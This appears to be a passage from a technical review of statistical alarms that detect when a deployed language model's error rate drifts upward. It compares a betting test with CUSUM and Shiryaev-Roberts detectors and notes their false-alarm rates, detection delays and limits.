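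The 5% false-alarm limit covers the entire lifetime of the service, with 2.5% allotted to the bet and 2.5% to the chance that a calculated limit is wrong. It holds however often the operator checks the result or replaces the model, provided every new configuration gets its own test and a share of the second 2.5%. The bet's accumulated capital carries over from one configuration to the next.

Dubey and Huo tested the alarm by replaying stored results from Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions. After 500 questions, most streams switched to a single subject. In 210 streams, the new subject had a miss rate above the limit, and the alarm went off in all of them within 5,000 questions. It did not go off in any of the 222 streams with a harmless switch or none. Many of the streams drew on the same questions, so the 432 results are not independent.

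In a separate simulation, the miss rate rose from 10% to different levels. The table gives the percentage of streams with an alarm. The CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts test received the true new rate in advance.

| | Betting test | CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate rises to 12.3% | 60.3 | 91.7 to 93.6 |
| Miss rate rises to 14.6% or more | 98.7 to 98.8 | 97.8 to 98.7 |
| No rise, over 20,000 questions | 3.6 | 19.3 to 27.4 |

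The older tests gave false alarms over the longer period because their thresholds were set for 5,000 questions. A different version of the betting test detected 75.8% of the smallest rises. When the scores behind the lists changed but the misses did not, the betting test gave a false alarm in 0.3% of streams. A conformal test for any change in the scores gave false alarms in up to 96.9% of streams.

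The alarm works only on questions whose correct answers eventually become known, though the operator may choose in advance to label only some of them. It also requires a finite list of possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to summaries or conversations. Operators who monitor those often use another language model as a judge, and the judge can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares tests for such a change. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation gave false alarms in 67% to 75% of streams without a change, compared with 3% for a betting test.

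Even a well-calibrated alarm can be slow, and some detectors miss most changes. In one experiment from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 6.7% of the changes in replayed sessions. One detector in that paper needed 40 turns before it could raise any alarm, although the first change came at turn 34.

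The hidden state can be read on every request without waiting for the correct answer, so monitoring it might shorten such delays. Dubey and Huo already let unlabelled signals trigger a new test of the system, as long as the operator limits how often they trigger one by mistake. A shift in a recurrent model's hidden states could be one of these signals, and the labelled answers would then show whether the shift had done any harm.
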